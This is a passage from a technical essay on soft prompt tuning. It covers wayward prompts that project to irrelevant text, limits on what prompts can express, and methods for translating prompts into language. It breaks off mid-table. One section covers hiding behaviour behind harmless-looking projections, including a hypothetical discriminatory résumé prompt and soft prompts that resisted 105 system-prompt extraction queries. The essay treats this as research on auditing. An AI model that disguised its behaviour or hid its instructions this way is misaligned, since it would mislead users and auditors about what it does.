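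The direction of that trend is plausible, but the difference is one percentage point on one easy dataset. The larger GPT-2 models have both more layers and longer embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show which helps. The researchers emphasize depth and the fact that each token is the nearest one for a whole region of embedding space.

### The control with true task definitions

Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct definitions of each task and repeated the experiment with these as targets. If the nearest words mattered to a soft prompt, it should be easier to train a good one near a correct definition than near irrelevant text. The average accuracy gap was 1.6%, against about 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. They took this as further evidence that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved".

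The paper's average gap is in percentage points for the true definitions but relative for the irrelevant texts. On SST-5, for example, accuracy with the true definition fell from 51.4% to 50.5%, which the paper gives as 0.9, although the relative drop is about 1.8%. On the relative scale, the average gaps are about 1.9% for the true definitions and 1.4% for the irrelevant texts, so the true definitions still do no better.

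The average depends heavily on Subj, where constraining the prompt to a true definition lowered performance by more than four percentage points. Without Subj, the relative drops are about 1.2% for true definitions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts. With only five definitions per task, neither difference means much.

This comparison also has a more basic limit, since it measures only the accuracy lost by staying near a text and leaves out any gained by starting there. On AGNews, prompts trained without a penalty reached 91.8% when they started at a true definition and 88.1% when they started at irrelevant texts. The gap measure cancels this advantage because it counts only the small drop that the penalty causes in each group. This is a single suggestive case, since any advantage on the other four datasets is at most about one point, and the definitions may have differed from the irrelevant texts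 in length. The control supports the claim that the task can be solved about equally well near true and irrelevant text, but it doesn't show that a soft prompt is unrelated to its task.

Later work on translating soft prompts contradicts that broader claim. Ramati and colleagues inserted the activations of soft prompts into a separate run of the same model, which then often described the task accurately. In a small experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained 10 vectors to make a model add or multiply a list of numbers with no written instruction. When asked about the vectors in isolation, the model returned only a generic word near them, but it could often describe the arithmetic task when asked in the context used for training. A prompt can thus contain information about the task that its nearest tokens don't reveal.

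### Ordinary training and newer models

The penalty experiment proves that a soft prompt can solve a task while projecting to arbitrary text. To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues had to choose a target text, start the prompt there and add a loss term to keep it nearby. Ordinary tuning has no such term, so a prompt trained that way might project to more informative text.

If a soft prompt that grades film reviews can project to any text, its projection isn't proof of what it does, because whoever trained it could have chosen the text. The projections of ordinary prompts could still be useful evidence on average, just as signatures are useful even though people can forge them. The paper provides less evidence on this point. It remarks that ordinary soft prompts project to seemingly irrelevant tokens and that different random starts lead to different prompts, but its measurements are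 of prompts trained to project to a chosen text.

The hypothesis also covers all models and datasets, but the main evidence comes from one family of models, released in 2019, and from tasks with two to six possible answers. It might be easier to hide a choice between a few labels in a prompt than to hide a complex behaviour.

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, provide evidence on both points from Llama 3.1 8B, a model about ten times larger than GPT-2 Large. They wanted to hide system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user's message. To do this, they trained a soft prompt to make the model respond as it would to the original instruction, such as one to answer questions in a pirate accent. They started from 10 random tokens and minimized the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts,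 with no penalty for moving away from the starting tokens.

The researchers measured how closely the model's answers to unseen questions from TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, matched those it gave under the original prompt. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, a blank prompt scored 0.28 and the soft prompt scored 0.42. Two sets of answers sampled from the original prompt scored 0.41 against each other. For summaries of news articles, the corresponding scores were 0.24, 0.47 and 0.44. The researchers kept the best score reached during optimization, as a company choosing a prompt would, which may explain why the soft prompts appear slightly better than the originals. Even so, the soft prompts clearly reproduced both a task and a style of writing.

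They then projected the trained vectors to their nearest tokens, using both cosine and Euclidean distance. When they reviewed the results manually, they found that the vast majority were still the random tokens from which training had started. Isolated words from the original instruction, such as "summary", sometimes appeared among them. On one measure of semantic similarity, the projected texts were no closer to the original instructions than random text was. They scored 0.24 and 0.26, while random text scored 0.27.

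Arbitrary projections arose here without any special term in the loss, which in one respect makes this stronger evidence than the GPT-2 experiment. It is not a replication, because the researchers did not try to reach a chosen text or vary a penalty. Zhang and colleagues saw the same persistence in much longer prompts. In prompts like these, waywardness results from initialization.

The result doesn't hold for every soft prompt. Lester and colleagues found clusters of related words near their T5 prompt vectors. Their learning rate was 30 times the one Khashabi and Pape used, which may have moved their vectors further from their starting points.

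### Irrelevant instructions made of real words

Waywardness suggests a gap between the meaning of words near a soft prompt and the prompt's effect. A similar gap appears when the prompt is ordinary text. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested more than 30 handwritten templates for deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They wrote five kinds:

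- instructive templates, which ask whether the hypothesis follows from the premise;
- moderately misleading ones, which ask about a related property, such as whether one sentence paraphrases the other;
- extremely misleading ones, which ask something like whether the text is sports news;
- irrelevant ones, which put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes;
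- null templates, which add no words at all.

They trained models on between 4 and 256 examples with each template. Irrelevant templates worked practically as well as instructive ones at every number of examples. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading template than with instructive ones, but which kind varied by model. Null templates were much worse overall, so the models were not simply ignoring the added text.

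Most of these experiments updated the model's weights during training, whereas waywardness arises when the model is frozen and only the prompt changes. A model whose weights change can learn the task from the examples and use the template as little more than a marker between the two sentences. Success with an irrelevant template then shows that the weights learned the task, but it is little evidence of what the words contributed. In a wayward soft prompt, the displaced vectors have to supply whatever the frozen model lacks for the task.

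Two of their tests left the model's weights unchanged. In one, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was given 16 worked examples in its input and did about equally well with every kind of template except the null ones. The other tested T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow written instructions, without any examples. It scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time, because all the sentences are grammatical, and scored 52.7%. But T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other kind, so the meaning of the instruction had some effect on it.

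The choice of answer words had a larger effect than the template. With 32 training examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller language model, by 22.2 percentage points. Misleading templates with the natural answers "yes" and "no" often did much better than clear instructions with arbitrary answers such as "cat" and "dog". This is consistent with "terrible" and "Category" appearing in the GPT-2 projections. In both settings, information about the possible answers seems to matter more than a description of the task. The evidence for soft prompts is much weaker, though, because it consists of a few printed examples.

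Webson and Pavlick conclude that there is little evidence that these models understand instructions as people do. Their models are now old, but *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports a related effect in large language models. Prompts deliberately unrelated to the task improved performance in mathematics, reasoning about stories and answering factual questions. *Spurious Prompts* finds that these prompts are no closer in meaning to the task than random text is, so they don't appear to describe the task indirectly.

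All of these text prompts consist of real tokens, so a prompt's apparent meaning can differ from its effect even when the prompt stays within the vocabulary. Soft prompts add a second problem, because the nearest text isn't the input the model received.

### Harmful prompts with harmless projections

Khashabi and colleagues warn that someone could present a harmful soft prompt under a harmless description. They imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants by their résumés. The prompt discriminates against a minority group, intentionally or not. To reassure customers, the company shows them the nearest-token projection, which describes a fair ranking by qualifications. A customer who tests the prompt on a few résumés might not notice the discrimination if none came from members of that group.

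The researchers did not train a discriminatory prompt. Their experiments show that a projection can conceal a prompt's main task, but not that it can conceal a bias affecting a few inputs. Concealing such a bias seems a small further step, because a prompt with a fair-sounding target text would have to behave normally on most résumés. It might therefore need to move less from the embeddings of its target text than a prompt that projects to a line of C++ but classifies film reviews.

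One check is to run the model on the projected text and compare its answers with those from the soft prompt. This would expose the C++ example, because the code alone doesn't make GPT-2 grade reviews. It might miss the résumé prompt, because the fair description and the discriminatory vectors could produce nearly the same ranking for most applicants. The difference would appear only if the test included people from the affected group.

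Pape and colleagues used soft prompts to hide system prompts deliberately, and tested them with 105 queries designed to make a model reveal its instructions. An average of 15.5 queries recovered the full text of the written pirate prompt, while none recovered it from the soft prompt. The same was true of the six other styles they tried. The comparison favours the soft prompts somewhat, because it is based on recovering the original wording, which a model given a soft prompt never received. The researchers also reviewed the responses by hand and found no useful leaks.

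One might hope to recover a readable prompt by searching for vectors that both do the task and project to fluent text. Khashabi and colleagues describe this as maximizing

P(D | p) × P(projection of p)

where the first factor is large when the soft prompt p solves the task, and the second is large when its projection is likely text. Waywardness means that both can be large while the text is irrelevant. A good score therefore doesn't ensure a faithful description.

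Pape and colleagues tried a version of this search on their hidden prompts, adjusting a soft prompt to make its projection more fluent while keeping the model's responses the same. They recovered only the isolated words they had already seen. They suspect that small changes to the vectors rarely changed the nearest tokens. When they searched directly over real tokens for a text with the same effect, they recovered fragments such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent", surrounded by incoherent text. This attack needs access to the model and the trained vectors. It succeeded in part because real tokens had to produce the behaviour without the displacements that the projection discards.

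## Why a small region of embedding space can hold many behaviours

A wayward soft prompt makes the model perform its task even though the prompt is close enough to an unrelated text to project to it. The neighbourhood of a text must therefore contain vectors that make the model do very different things. This requires that many vectors project to the same text and that the model's output changes a lot between them. The first condition is easy to prove, but the second is harder, and most of the evidence for it comes from experiments.

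### Projection cells

Nearest-token projection divides the embedding space into cells, one for each token, and each cell contains all the vectors that project to its token. There are finitely many tokens and infinitely many vectors, so at least one cell must hold infinitely many vectors, but this argument allows the other cells to hold only a few. Khashabi and colleagues prove that every cell holds infinitely many vectors if the projection picks the nearest token under a distance metric.

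The proof uses the triangle inequality. Let m be the metric, let e be a token's embedding, and let r be half the distance from e to the nearest other embedding. Take any vector x that lies within r of e. For every other token embedding e′,

m(e, e′) ≤ m(e, x) + m(x, e′)

Since m(e, e′) is at least 2r and m(e, x) is less than r, the triangle inequality implies that m(x, e′) is more than r, so x is closer to e than to any other token. Under Euclidean distance, the points within r of e form a solid ball, which contains infinitely many vectors. In a prompt of L vectors, each vector can move within its own ball without changing the projected text.

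The paper states this for any metric, which is slightly too broad. Under the discrete metric, any two different points are at distance 1, so the ball around e contains only e. More importantly, the proof doesn't cover the dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues used for their projections. Under the dot product, the cell of a token with embedding e contains every vector p for which p·e is larger than p·e′ for every other token embedding e′. Any positive multiple of such a p is also in the cell, so a nonempty cell contains infinitely many vectors. But some cells can be empty. If e is the average of two other embeddings, p·e is the average of their dot products with p, so it can't exceed both. The GPT-2 prompts reproduced their target texts almost completely, so empty cells must be rare among the tokens in those texts.

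Khashabi and colleagues propose that a projection chosen at random from all possible ones would also map infinitely many vectors to every token. The conclusion is reasonable, but their proof assumes without justification that families of sets with equally many members are equally probable. The proposition also adds little to the explanation of waywardness, because a random projection need not group a token's vectors into a region.

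Waywardness requires vectors in the same cell to have different effects on the model, so large cells are not enough. If a model's first layer replaced each incoming vector with the nearest token's embedding, its cells would be unchanged, but all the vectors in a cell would have the same effect. A soft prompt would then have the same effect as its projected text. The proposition guarantees many vectors per token, but doesn't establish how many behaviours they produce.

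### Sensitivity and depth

Khashabi and colleagues attribute the variety of behaviours to the model's depth. A soft prompt enters the model before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small difference between two prompts.

A simple function shows how a small range of inputs can produce a wide range of outputs. Let f(x) = 2x when x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 2 − 2x when x is larger. A small network layer can compute f, and a stack of nine such layers applies it nine times. The inputs 0 and 0.001 then produce the outputs 0 and 0.512, because each layer doubles the gap between them. As the input rises from 0 to 1/512, about 0.2% of the input range, the output covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

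Khashabi and colleagues cite Telgarsky (2016) and Raghu and colleagues (2017) for the general claim that depth increases expressivity. Such work shows what deep networks can compute, but not that a trained language model is this sensitive around the embeddings of real words, and training might well produce a more stable model. Sensitivity alone is also not enough, because a useful prompt has to produce the right answers across a whole dataset, and gradient descent has to be able to find it.

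The researchers fairly call their explanation an intuition. They support it by comparing four sizes of GPT-2, which doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of width. The wayward prompts are better evidence, because they show directly that the regions around many texts contain good prompts for five tasks in GPT-2, whatever the reason.

### How much one vector can specify

Petrov et al. prove that a free vector can select among far more outputs than a token can. A deterministic model that receives a single token can produce at most V different outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. They construct a small transformer that can produce any of the V^N sequences of N tokens, depending on the single free vector it receives.

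The construction stores the output in the vector. Number the tokens from 1 to V, and encode the sequence Y₁, …, Y_N as

p = ((Y₁ − 1)/V, …, (Y_N − 1)/V)

With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the sequence 4, 9, 1 becomes (0.3, 0.8, 0). At each step, the attention layer extracts the number for the current position, and the later layers convert it into a token. A similar network can implement any rule that assigns an output token to each input token. There are 10^10 such rules, and a one-token text prompt can select only ten of them.

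This construction also shows that one cell can hold many behaviours, at least in a network built by hand. The network never uses the content of the ordinary token embeddings, so we can put them anywhere. Suppose we put one token's embedding at the centre of the cube that contains all the codes, and all the others far away. Every code then projects to that token, so its cell contains a prompt for every possible output.

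Petrov et al. point out that real transformers learn from tokens, not from lookup tables packed into vectors. They got 24,426 distinct completions from LLaMA-7B by trying each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt. By varying a single free vector, they got 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs in a search that wasn't exhaustive. So a real model can use the extra freedom, but 46,812 is tiny compared with the number of possible ten-token sequences.

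*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, by Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), gives a much better idea of the capacity. They froze a language model, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and optimized the vector until the model predicted that text. They trained a new vector for each text, so this is prompt tuning with a dataset of one example.

A single vector was enough for Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce passages of 1,568 tokens from old books. The model reached the same length on fan fiction published after its release, so it can't simply have memorized the texts. For random words, which are almost impossible for a language model to predict, the maximum was 792 tokens.

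In these figures, a length counts as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The model was given the correct preceding tokens at each step, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones. It could also predict many tokens of ordinary prose without the vector. For the books, the vector increased the number of correct predictions by about 1,094.

Counting bits gives a rough upper limit on capacity. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(db) values, and a token from a vocabulary of size V can carry up to log₂V bits, so the vector can specify at most db / log₂V arbitrary tokens. For d = 2,048, b = 16 and V = 128,256, this is 32,768 / 16.97, or about 1,931 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has embeddings twice as long, so its limit is about 3,862.

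Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. In Llama 3.1 8B the reduction was about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for random words, or around 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. How much text a vector can hold depends on more than the model's size. Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 512 tokens of book text, but Pythia 2.8B, with more than twice as many parameters, could reproduce only 128.

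The researchers let the vectors move anywhere, so they measured the capacity of the whole embedding space rather than one cell. But in thousands of dimensions, narrowing a region reduces its capacity surprisingly little. If each of 4,096 numbers has 16 bits and takes evenly spaced values, a region 1,000 times narrower in every direction still leaves about 6 bits per number, or roughly 24,600 bits in total, which is several times more than the trained vectors used. Whether a model can distinguish such close vectors again depends on its sensitivity, and the capacity of a small region around a token has yet to be measured.

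Text prompts are more limited than soft prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers in response to text prompts whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. They also prove that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that always succeeds. The limit on answers does not apply to soft prompts, which earlier proofs show can make a suitable transformer memorize any finite dataset.

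### What a soft prompt cannot change

Despite this capacity, a soft prompt can't make a frozen attention head redistribute its attention among the words of the text. Petrov et al. derive this from the formula for attention. For a given position in the text, the head computes a score for each of the n positions it can attend to. Let w₁, …, w_n be the exponentials of those scores, and let v₁, …, v_n be the value vectors that the head computes at those positions. The attention to position j and the head's output are

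A_j = w_j / (w₁ + … + w_n)

t = A₁v₁ + … + A_nv_n

Now add one soft prompt vector in front of the text, with exponentiated score w₀ and value v₀. In the first layer, the embeddings of the text are the same as before, so w₁, …, w_n and their values don't change. The only difference is an extra w₀ in the denominator. If a is the attention that the prompt vector receives, the new attention to word j is (1 − a)A_j, and the new output is

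t′ = a·v₀ + (1 − a)·t

Every word loses the same fraction of the attention it receives. The output moves part of the way toward v₀. The text affects how far the output moves, but not v₀ itself.

Suppose two words have exponentiated scores 3 and 1, and values (4, 0) and (0, 4). The prompt vector has an exponentiated score of 4 and the value (−1, 5).

| | Without prompt | With prompt | Weights changed to reverse the attention |
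|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to prompt vector | none | 0.5 | none |
| Attention to word 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Attention to word 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Output | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

The ratio of attention between the words stays at 3 to 1, but the prompt still produces the output that reversed attention would have given. This match holds for only one input. Suppose another text has the same scores but the values are exchanged, so word 1 has (0, 4) and word 2 has (4, 0). Reversed attention now gives (3, 1), while the prompt gives (0, 4). A fixed displacement can imitate a new attention pattern on a particular text but can't replace the pattern across texts.

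A prompt of L vectors can move the output toward L different points, in proportions that depend on the text. But Petrov et al. found that models divided attention among the positions of a trained prefix in nearly the same way for every input, so the extra vectors added less flexibility than they could have. Most layers also have several heads, and the formula applies to each separately, so a prompt can take more attention from some heads than from others. This changes the balance between skills that different heads have learned.

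Petrov et al. tested these ideas on small transformers with prefix tuning, which is at least as powerful as a soft prompt because it can add trainable vectors at every layer. They first trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did perfectly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Prefix tuning with one vector reached 0%, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

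The result was very different when the model already had the necessary skills. A model with four heads was trained on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. With a prefix for one task, its accuracy on that task rose to between 90% and 98%. A 40-layer model trained on the same mixture could also learn from a prefix to sort and then add one, with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen the two steps combined. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

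A lack of trainable parameters alone does not explain the prefix's failure on the counting task. In a four-layer model, Petrov et al. compared a 12-vector prefix with LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weights, using the same number of parameters for each. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, and the prefix reached 0%.

### Deeper models

The formula for one head is exact only in the first layer. By the second layer, the prompt has changed the activations of the text, which can alter which words attend to which. Petrov et al. worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The new score between two positions is the old score scaled down, plus a constant and two terms, each depending on the content of one of the positions. The prompt can therefore make certain words attract more attention from everywhere, but it can't give the layer a new way of matching pairs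 of words. Real models also have feed-forward layers between the attention layers, which make the effects much harder to describe.

Petrov et al. called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in their 2023 preprint. In their ICLR 2024 abstract, they wrote "potentially less expressive" and added that such prompts "may not" be able to learn tasks that need new attention patterns. The later wording fits the evidence better, since the proof covers a single layer and the experiments used toy models.

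Other theoretical work identifies both limits and capabilities of prompt tuning. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset that a single-layer transformer can't memorize through prompt tuning, and extends the analysis to several layers. Two of the examples share a token, and the outputs for that token are too closely linked for a prompt to set them independently. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that a transformer with one attention head can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) obtains a similar result with eight layers and a special activation function.

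These positive results depend on choosing the frozen weights well, so they are consistent with the limits that Petrov et al. found in their small models. A network designed to take instructions from a prompt can do almost anything, much as a computer can run any program. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) notes that ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce such weights or anything close to them.

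### Prompting as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* analyses the same limits using probability. A network that learns to predict sequences from many tasks should come to act like a Bayesian predictor. At each step, this predictor estimates how probable each task is, given the tokens so far, and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A text prompt adds evidence about the task, and a good prompt raises the probability of the desired task close to 1.

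The researchers tested this with coin flips, where the ideal predictions are known exactly. They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each from a coin with a randomly chosen bias. One network was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that updates an internal memory as it reads a sequence. They looked for prompts that would prepare the trained networks for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

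After k heads in n flips, the ideal prediction of heads for a coin of unknown bias is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the prompt should make this prediction 20% and keep it there. A text prompt of six flips gives 2/8, or 25%, with one head and 12.5% with none, so neither reaches the target. New flips also still change the prediction. If the first real flip after the one-head prompt is heads, the prediction rises to 33%. A prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would solve both problems, but it is long for such a simple task.

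In both networks, a soft prompt of six trained vectors reached the performance of an ideal predictor that knows the coin, while the best of the 64 possible six-flip prompts did not. Each vector had 128 numbers, so the prompt had 768 parameters. Soft prompts trained on sequences of 50 flips performed only slightly worse on sequences of 200.

The soft prompts also produced unusual activations. In PCA plots, the transformer's internal state reached places that sequences of real flips did not, yet the network still processed the following flips normally. PCA plots can't exaggerate distances, so the separation is real. This is fairly direct evidence that a soft prompt can produce off-manifold activations, although only in a very small network.

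The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a coin with 20% heads or one with 80% heads, with equal probability. An ideal predictor has to keep both possibilities open and rule out everything between them. After ten heads in a row, it should predict heads with a probability of 80%, whereas a predictor that considers every bias would predict 92%. No sequence of flips can produce this combination of beliefs from a uniform distribution over biases, because updating on flips always leads to a distribution with a single peak.

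Soft prompts don't have to obey that rule, since they don't correspond to any sequence of flips. They improved the predictions but didn't reach the ideal in either network, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning reached it in both, as did LoRA in the transformer. The Bayesian account's prediction of failure was therefore correct for soft prompts, although the account doesn't strictly apply to them.

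### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Surprisingly, six soft prompt vectors made an untrained transformer with random weights predict the two-coin mixture quite well. The network's predictions were also close to ideal when each sequence came from a coin of random bias, a task that requires it to adjust its predictions as it sees more flips. Text prompts had no useful effect. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, though the prompts' training may not have finished.

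An untrained network has learned nothing about coins that a prompt could retrieve. But its random attention layer still mixes information from all the earlier flips, so its activations probably contain something like the proportion of heads. The soft prompt may only have to shift those activations so that the later random layers turn them into a sensible prediction. This mechanism is a guess, but it would explain why a few vectors were enough.

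Hsu and Lai prove that a related mechanism works for a very broad class of functions. Their network has a single attention layer with random weights, and its only input apart from the prompt is one query point x. They construct n prompt vectors from n examples, each of which pairs a point x_i with a value y_i. The network's output is then approximately

(K₁y₁ + … + K_ny_n) / (K₁ + … + K_n), where K_i = exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2h²)

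This is a standard statistical estimate that averages the known values, with more weight on points nearer to x. The constant h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so it matches this estimate if each prompt vector produces the right score and value. Such vectors exist for almost all random network weights, and they encode the whole function, so the network only has to compute the average.

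This agrees with the formula for one attention head. With only one query point, there is no attention between words to rearrange, so all the flexibility comes from how the query divides its attention among the prompt vectors. That division hardly varied in the trained prefixes that Petrov et al. examined, which suggests that real prompts don't often work this way.

If the points vary along ten dimensions, halving the method's error can take about 64 times as many prompt vectors. The vectors must also get longer as their number grows, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the small region around a token.

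Language tasks seem to need knowledge that GPT-2 learns in training, which a few thousand numbers in a prompt can't replace. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefix tuning to test what information GPT-2 encodes, and repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights. The random model did barely better than always giving the most common answer, and the prefix had apparently learned little more than which answer that was.

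A soft prompt that works on a trained language model therefore almost certainly depends on features the model has learned. But it may use them by pushing the activations into a state that no text produces, rather than by calling up a concept or skill as an instruction would. The coin experiments suggest looking for the difference by testing soft prompts on sequences longer than those used to tune them. Soft prompts for the trained transformer still worked well at four times the tuning length, while performance in the untrained one fell rapidly as soon as sequences exceeded the tuning length.

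## Attempts to translate soft prompts into language

If a soft prompt works by calling up a skill the model already has, someone should be able to name that skill. Nearest-token projection rarely does this, so researchers have used language models to translate soft prompts. Some question the same model the prompt steers, and others train a copy of it to write descriptions. These descriptions are often fluent and correct about the task, but it is harder to tell whether they explain the prompt, because a correct description of the task can leave out much of what the prompt does.

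### Two criteria and a trade-off

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues set two criteria for an interpretable prompt. Its text should be faithful, capturing what the soft prompt does, and scrutable, so that a person can understand it. The line of C++ that grades film reviews is at least recognizable as code, but it is not faithful.

The researchers define three measures of faithfulness for nearest-token projection:

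- the average squared distance between each vector and its nearest token;
- the difference between the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens under the soft prompt and under the projected text;
- the difference in task performance between the two.

These measures can disagree. A wayward prompt may be very close to its nearest tokens but perform far better than they do. The last measure is the most useful for translations, because it also works when the description and the soft prompt have different lengths.

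They measure scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. For a text of L tokens t₁, …, t_L, it is

exp(−(1/L) · Σ log p(t_i | t₁, …, t_{i−1}))

where GPT2-XL supplies the probabilities.

The researchers claim that projection loses all the gain from training, but they give no measurement to support this. Ju and colleagues did find a loss that large on film and product reviews.

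The soft prompts that Patel and Wang's group trained are weak evidence about readability. The best prompts for T5-small reached 62% accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions, but about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so these prompts may have learned only to answer "yes" every time. Their projections consist largely of Romanian words and fragments, but "yes" appears repeatedly. The researchers present these projections as unreadable, but the repeated "yes" may reflect what the prompts learned.

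The researchers then added readability to the training objective. They first tried PEZ, which projects the vectors to real tokens at every step, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original vectors. It reached 38%, the same as with no prompt, so they didn't pursue it. They measured the trade-off with RLPrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to search for prompts made of real tokens. They ran it with DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, on SST-2 film reviews.

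| Prompt length | Weight on perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0 | 81 | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| 5 tokens | 0.01 | 71 | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| 15 tokens | 0 | 78 | Platform Offline Remote Student Station … |
| 15 tokens | 0.01 | 69 | Site Site Site Manager Manager … |

With no reward for accuracy, the prompts scored 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers call the trade-off fundamental, but the examples show a simpler problem. Rewarding low perplexity encouraged repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict, so the prompts lost accuracy without becoming readable. The researchers suggest that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability.

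The experiment also used text prompts, which are faithful by definition because each one is its own projection. It therefore doesn't measure how much a soft prompt would lose if its projection had to be readable. Khashabi and colleagues came closer to measuring this and found a loss of only about 1%, but their readable text didn't accurately describe what the prompts did. It is hard to make a projection both readable and faithful.

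### Patching a prompt into a description

Ramati and colleagues gave up on replacing vectors with tokens. Their method, InSPEcT, places a soft prompt's activations at a point in a text where the model would normally write a task description. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt alone and record the activations at its n positions in some layer ℓ.
2. Write a target prompt that lists descriptions of a few other tasks, with their labels, and ends with n placeholders, each an "x".
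3. Run the model on the target prompt, and in some layer ℓ* replace the activations at the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

One of the listed descriptions, for example, is the question of whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. If the model treats the inserted activations as another task, it should continue with a description in the same style. That description can be any length and can combine information from all the vectors.

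For each of the five datasets from the waywardness experiments, the researchers trained three prompts at each of four lengths, from 7 to 56 vectors. They tested Llama 2 7B and two Llama 3 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They scored the descriptions by counting how many of the task's labels appeared and by computing ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1.

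The best descriptions named every label and reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. A 14-vector prompt for SST-2 produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which correctly describes the task. Descriptions generally improved as the prompts became longer and more accurate.

Word overlap overstates the accuracy of the descriptions, however. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66, but of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.8, half received a 2 and only four received a 4.

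The labels seem to come from the soft prompt. None of the listed tasks was among those tested, and when the researchers used an empty target prompt with a soft prompt for AGNews, the model produced a list that began "World! Business! Technology!" and later included sports. Labels are probably the easiest information to recover, because the soft prompt has to make the model output them.

Even the labels in the descriptions are sometimes incomplete. Descriptions of SST-5 prompts often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The researchers suggest that those prompts may not have captured all five grades of sentiment. But the prompts with such descriptions made the model label 43% of the terrible reviews as "terrible", so the descriptions left out a label that the prompts used regularly.

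Ramati and colleagues also tried a few accurate descriptions as prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy with soft prompt (%) | Accuracy with description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 95 | 8.4 |
| SST-2 | 90 | 75 |
| Subj | 96 | 62 |

The AGNews description only listed five topics. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model was presumably not answering with a valid label. The researchers reasonably don't intend their descriptions to replace soft prompts, but this leaves them without the most direct test of faithfulness.

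Better evidence comes from SNLI, a dataset where the model must decide how two sentences are related. Some words in SNLI are known shortcuts because they occur more often with one answer than with the others. The researchers trained ten soft prompts, saved them at several stages of training, and used a target prompt to get descriptions of the features the task relies on. When a description contained a shortcut word, the model tended to give the associated answer too often on examples with that word, while the average bias was about zero for shortcut words the description left out.

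This is the study's most interesting result, since no task definition mentions these shortcuts. But the words could simply become more frequent, and the bias stronger, with more training. Comparing prompts from the same stage of training would rule that out.

Choosing the layers is a practical weakness of InSPEcT. When Kongsomjit and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, each of the two layers had 32 options, which made 1,024 pairs, and most produced nonsense. Testing every pair took about 25 minutes per dataset on one A100 GPU. A search also needs a way to score the results, and someone inspecting an unknown prompt can't use the obvious one, comparison with the true task description. They could choose the layers using prompts for known tasks, but the same pair may not work for the next prompt.

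### A trained translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a model to translate soft prompts into language. They used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had trained the soft prompts for, to read 20 soft prompt vectors and write a description. Each training example paired a soft prompt with a text, so they first had to train thousands of soft prompts, each on its own dataset.

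The researchers built two collections of tasks and trained a translator for each. The first has 5,500 synthetic classification datasets, each with five related labels, such as "music", "films", "books", "art" and "software", and its translator had to write the list of labels. The second has 635 general language tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, and its translator had to write each task's instruction. The researchers held back some tasks from each collection for testing.

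They scored lists of labels by recall (the share of true labels that appear in the translation) and by F1, which also penalizes extra words. For the general tasks, they used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and a measure of similarity in meaning.

| Test | Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic classification | Recall | 0.80 | 0 |
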